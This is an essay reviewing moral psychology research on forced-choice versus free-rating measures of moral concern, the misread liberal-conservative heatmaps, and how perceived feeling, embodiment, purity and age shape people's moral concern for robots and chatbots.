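In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019), Waytz, Iyer and colleagues gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among 16 categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). Liberals divided their units more evenly between humans and non-humans.

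In a task like this, trade-offs appear by arithmetic. Every unit that goes to humans is a unit that non-humans don't get, so across participants the two amounts correlate at exactly −1. Even if people scattered their units at random, any two of the 16 categories would correlate at about −0.07 on average. Waytz and colleagues saw the problem and ran a second study, in which 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked. More conservative participants again gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation was only 0.14. (The samples are small enough that the drop could be due to chance.)

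They also found that political views were unrelated to the total number of units people gave, and concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute moral regard rather than in how much they have. This resembles the conclusion about tree-huggers and human-lovers, and it has an additional weakness. Participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, so a few people who typed very long numbers can outweigh everyone else, and the absence of a correlation means little.

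The 2019 paper became famous for two heatmaps, one for liberals and one for conservatives, drawn over concentric rings. The brightest area was much further out on the liberals' map. According to *Viral heatmap gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the picture to imply that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

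The heatmaps came from a separate task in which participants clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. A click on an outer ring meant that the person's concern reached that far, presumably including everyone closer to the centre, so the heatmaps don't show that caring about nature means caring less about people. They are easy to misread because the paper's caption describes them as "indicating highest moral allocation".

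Law, Young and two colleagues tested the popular reading directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). Liane Young also co-wrote the 2019 paper. In a nationally representative sample of 1,000 US adults who completed the short form of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people who gave human outgroups higher ratings also tended to give their own relatives higher ratings. The researchers then reanalysed four online samples with 3,201 people. Liberals had larger moral circles overall because they showed more concern for marginalized people and the environment, and no less for family and friends.

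Finally, 899 new participants did both kinds of task. Their concern for distant others came at the expense of concern for close ones when they had to divide 100 points, but not when they rated each category freely. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends. People across the political spectrum still put close relationships first, and Law told Dolan that political differences in concern for distant targets often accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation.

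This comparison shows most clearly that the method can create the trade-off. It mostly concerns family versus everyone else, so it is only indirect evidence about whether concern for forests competes with concern for foreigners. Still, the finding that liberals were more concerned about both marginalized people and the environment is hard to reconcile with the idea that more concern for one must mean less for the other.

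Forced choices are still worth studying because some real decisions have that form. A donor with £100 cannot give all of it to both a rainforest charity and a refugee charity, and a government that creates a national park by evicting the people who live there has chosen between nature and people. A points task may be a fair guide to what someone would do in such cases, but it is a poor guide to whether a person who joins a campaign to save a reef will care less about asylum seekers, since joining doesn't require her to.

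Even when resources are fixed, wider moral concern may reduce what people keep for themselves rather than what they give to others. *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries* covers 51,404 adults who divided a fixed amount between themselves, a national charity and an international one. Those with wider moral circles gave more to both charities and kept less for themselves.

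## What the findings suggest about moral concern for artificial agents

Rottman's findings are about people, animals and ecosystems, so applying them to robots and chatbots requires inference. He does not appear to have published research devoted to AI or taken a public position on it. None of the five research questions on his Franklin & Marshall College profile mentions machines, although one is about how moral concerns can be expanded. He teaches a course called "Minds, Machines, and Morals", but the college describes it as an introduction to cognitive science and moral psychology.

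Papers on AI's moral standing cite Rottman's 2021 study of tree-huggers and human-lovers because it included some machines. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, report that participants in Rottman's study put self-driving cars, supercomputers and intelligent robots in the fringes, the zone for minimal concern. The hypotheses in the study's abstract are only about animals, ecosystems and people, so the machines were a side issue. Explaining why people put them in the fringes requires drawing on what Rottman says about nature.

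### Perceived feeling

If harm-based concern works for machines as Rottman thinks it works for animals, we would expect people to care more about a machine when they think it can feel. Ladak and colleagues collected relevant ratings from 975 American adults. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn from a pool of 14 AIs and 12 other things. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how much each entity could plan and control itself, and how much it could feel pain and pleasure. They also rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The average of these last two ratings is its score for moral standing.

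Participants thought the AIs could feel very little. Average scores for feeling ranged from 4.9 for the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, to 16.9 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, and ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock. The Roomba and Jennie also had the lowest and highest scores among the AIs for moral standing, at 18.4 and 35.9, and Jennie ranked below an ant. Participants were judging the products of a couple of years ago from short descriptions, so the scores may have changed since.

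Jennie is a good case for Rottman's account because participants rated it lowest of all the AIs on planning and self-control. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest on planning and self-control but was in the lower half for moral standing. Across the 14 AIs, each extra point for feeling was associated with about 0.43 more points of moral standing, compared with about 0.20 for each extra point for planning and self-control.

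But perceived feeling doesn't explain most of the differences in moral standing between machines. Jennie scored 12 points higher than the Roomba for feeling, which at that rate accounts for only about 5 of the 17.5 points between them in moral standing. Bodies may explain some of the rest. The four AIs with the most moral standing were Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, and a self-driving Tesla. Participants thought Spot and the Tesla no more able to feel than ChatGPT but gave them more moral standing. *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, a 2026 paper on robot abuse, also cites earlier studies in which more humanlike robots drew more empathy and moral concern. But the Roomba had the least moral standing even though it has a body. Some participants may also have been thinking of the owner's repair bill, although Ladak and colleagues looked into this explanation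 and thought it unlikely.

Like the experiments on musical animals, these ratings leave the direction of causation uncertain. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, they varied whether they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did. The measure of moral consideration asked about AI in general, so the effect extended beyond the AI described.

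This is the best evidence that harm-based concern can extend to machines. It is imperfect because participants who read that an AI was sentient also assumed it was more autonomous. But autonomy alone had a weaker effect than sentience, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A larger limitation is that the experimenters told people the AI could feel. Outside an experiment, people have to judge this for themselves, and ratings of real products suggest that most think the products can't feel.

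Musicality may be one cue that affects people's moral concern for artificial agents. Adena Schachner, who worked with Rottman on the musicality study, later ran similar experiments with an android. In the first experiment in *Perceived musicality in an android increases positive social attributions* (Lin and Schachner, 2025), 192 people saw the android move in time with music, out of time with it, or without music. In the second, 160 people saw it move with or without headphones, which implied music that the participants couldn't hear. In both experiments, people rated the android as warmer, more competent and less discomforting when it seemed more musical. They did not rate how wrong it would be to harm it, so the experiments support a link between musicality and perceived warmth but don't test whether that warmth leads to moral concern.

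People also seem to care whether a machine is good. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 people compared pairs of imaginary AIs that differed in features such as intelligence, body and cooperativeness. Acting on moral judgments made the most difference to how wrong people thought it would be to harm an AI, slightly more than expressing emotions and nearly three times as much as high intelligence. This fits the older finding that people show more moral concern for benevolent creatures than for harmful ones, and the effect does not obviously depend on whether people think the AI can feel.

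Moral concern for AI may also depend on how threatening people find it. Rottman has pointed out that anthropomorphizing an animal reduces concern for it when people see it as a competitor, and machines can compete with people for work and resources. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. Both descriptions still raised moral consideration, so the perceived threat did not cancel the concern, but it might for someone who expects to lose a job to the machine.

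### Natural things and made things

Purity-based concern should give machines much less protection. On Rottman's account, it applies to things that people regard as sacred or as having a proper natural order, and a robot has only the purpose its manufacturer gave it. A person who objects on purity grounds to a gravel track through an ancient wood has no comparable reason to object to a scratch on a robot.

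One of the 12 other entities in the study by Ladak and colleagues was a river. Participants thought it less able to plan than any of the AIs and no more able to feel, yet they gave it far more moral standing. So people can give something considerable moral standing while seeing almost no mind in it, as these participants did for the river but not for the AIs.

The researchers' statistical model shows the same pattern. For something that scores 30 for planning and self-control and 10 for feeling, it predicts a moral standing of about 27 if the thing is an AI and about 41 if it isn't. However, the 41 is an average across a group that includes toddlers, cats, a corporation and a dinner plate, so the gap does not isolate the effect of being artificial.

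Being natural is not enough either. A rock had the lowest moral standing of any entity, at 11.7, though it is as natural and as mindless as the river. Rottman could reply that purity-based concern attaches to whole systems, and that nobody thinks of a loose rock as something one can defile. But there are other explanations for the river's higher standing. Participants read that rivers provide fresh water and support ecosystems, so they may have been thinking of the people who drink from the river or the fish that live in it. A canal would have made a useful comparison, since it can hold the same water and fish. If people cared much less about polluting a canal than a river, that would be better evidence that naturalness itself matters.

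In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj write that environmental philosophers exclude intelligent machines from moral concern because the machines are neither alive nor natural. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj disagree, and argue that such machines can and should count. A xenobot, a microscopic robot that scientists make from living frog cells, is difficult to classify for anyone who relies on both conditions, because it is alive but designed. Rottman's account also gives no clear prediction about whether people would want to protect a xenobot from contamination or would regard it as contamination.

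Purity-based concern also extends beyond nature. One of the impure acts in Rottman's studies with Young was drawing graffiti on churches, which have no minds but which people protect because they regard them as sacred. A machine could in principle gain the same protection. Suppose a family keeps a chatbot that speaks in the voice of their dead mother. They might be horrified if somebody deleted it or made it tell dirty jokes, even if they did not believe it could feel. As with the forest that belongs to God, it is doubtful whether this concern gives the chatbot moral standing, because the family would probably say that the vandal had wronged their mother or them, rather than the chatbot.

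In the dosage studies, amount mattered more for harms than for impure acts, which suggests a way to find out which kind of concern people have for a machine. Researchers could ask people how wrong it is to destroy two companion robots and how wrong it is to destroy fifty. Destroying fifty should seem clearly worse if people think of the robots as victims, but the difference should be smaller if they think of the act as a desecration. The test would show whether judgments about robots follow the pattern for harm or for purity, though it would not settle the dispute with Gray about what lies behind purity judgments.

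Concern for purity could also lead people to oppose machines. If a company released robotic bees to pollinate a wild meadow, some people would feel that the bees did not belong there, even if the bees harmed no creature. Their concern would be for the meadow. The same reasoning leads some people to support shooting introduced deer, though hardly anyone would feel sorry for the robotic bees if they were removed.

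### Ranking machines above people

Probably far fewer people rank machines above marginalized groups than rank nature above those groups. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey by Pauketat and Anthis in which people placed AI and robots further from the centre of their moral circles than apple trees and even murderers. In average American scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, murderers and other villains ranked far below refugees.

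Some people will rank machines higher than that, and the lesson of the tree-hugger research applies to them. Suppose a researcher finds that people who value a companion chatbot more than refugees see relatively little mind in refugees. As with tree-huggers, sorting people by what they rank higher could produce this pattern, so the finding would not prove that affection for chatbots leads people to dehumanize others.

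Machines might be different because they can do things that people normally do. Seeing a mind in a forest need not affect how anyone sees a shop assistant. But a chatbot answers questions, apologizes and offers comfort, so customers may come to think of the chatbot and the assistant as two versions of the same thing. If they also think the chatbot has only a limited mind, the comparison could lower their view of the assistant. It could also raise it. Pauketat and colleagues describe an "AI effect", in which people try to distinguish humans from advanced AI that shares human attributes. Someone who reacts this way might see more in the assistant after talking to the machine. Comparing people who already like chatbots with people who don't cannot distinguish these possibilities. This requires experiments that change how humanlike a machine seems and then measure how participants see other people.

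*Saving the Robot or the Human?*, a 2019 study, used moral dilemmas that forced people to choose between a robot and a human. Ladak and colleagues report that people were less willing to sacrifice humanlike robots than mechanical ones. Greater concern for the robot came at a human's expense because the dilemmas allowed no other outcome. Like the tasks in which people divide 100 points among family and strangers, these dilemmas are a poor guide to whether someone who is kind to a robot at home will be less kind to the neighbours.

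### Children, robots and age

Children see robots as much more able to think, feel and be hurt than adults do. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The children rated how much this hurt Drew and how much Drew could think (for example, plan and remember) and feel (for example, fear and hunger). The researchers then asked 156 adults the same questions. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

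| Question | Group | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Drew think and plan? | Children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| | Adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Can Drew feel? | Children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| | Adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Did it hurt Drew? | Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| | Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot was fairly good at thinking and planning, but no more able to feel than the bear and no more hurt by mistreatment than the bear was. The children thought the robot could feel a good deal and that Matt had hurt it almost as much as he hurt the boy.

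A third experiment covered some of the ages in between, with 148 children aged 5 to 10. Older children attributed less feeling to the robot and were more willing to say that mistreating it was okay. The amount of feeling a child attributed to a target predicted the child's moral judgment better than the amount of thinking did. These results fit the idea that harm-based concern depends on attributing feeling, but they are correlational. Children may separately learn, at about the same age, that robots don't feel and that hitting them doesn't matter.

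The younger children's answers should be interpreted with caution because they were generous to almost everything. In the fourth experiment, 151 children received four tokens for each of several targets and could give some away or keep them to exchange for a prize. Reinecke and colleagues included a rock, partly to check whether children were only pretending that objects mattered. Some children gave the rock tokens, perhaps because they were playing along or wanted to look generous in front of the experimenter. Children did give the robot significantly more than the rock, and older children gave less to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger children did. Giving tokens to the robot took none away from the boy, however, so Reinecke and colleagues leave open what children would do if helping a robot meant neglecting a person.

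The decline resembles a wider pattern reviewed by Marshall and colleagues, in which moral circles narrow in several respects as children grow up. In one study, children aged five to nine tended to choose to save two dogs over one person, while adults chose to save one person over even 100 dogs. In another, which used a children's version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, four-year-olds put more animals and fewer people at the centre of their moral circle than ten-year-olds did.

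The reasons may differ, however. Adults who save the person know that dogs feel pain. Marshall and colleagues cite research in which adults put humans first even after researchers controlled for perceived intelligence and capacity to suffer. So concern for animals can shrink while people still believe they have minds, whereas with robots, the belief that they can be hurt fades too. If that is right, a machine that convinced adults it could feel would remove only one of the two obstacles to concern, and it might still rank well below a person, as dogs do.

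Marshall and colleagues suggest that children learn narrower norms from the people around them and come to realize that helping one individual may mean not helping another. If they are right about norms, the narrowing need not happen everywhere. They describe a study in which young children in five countries thought even strangers had a duty to help a child in need. Older children in Germany and the United States limited the duty to parents, but older children in Uganda were more likely than younger ones to extend it to strangers.

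Reinecke and colleagues tested children only in the United States and Canada, and began the later experiments before the pandemic. Their participants learned about robots mainly from stories and toys. Children now growing up talking to chatbots may reach different conclusions about what a machine can feel, and the age difference in these experiments cannot show what they will think as adults.
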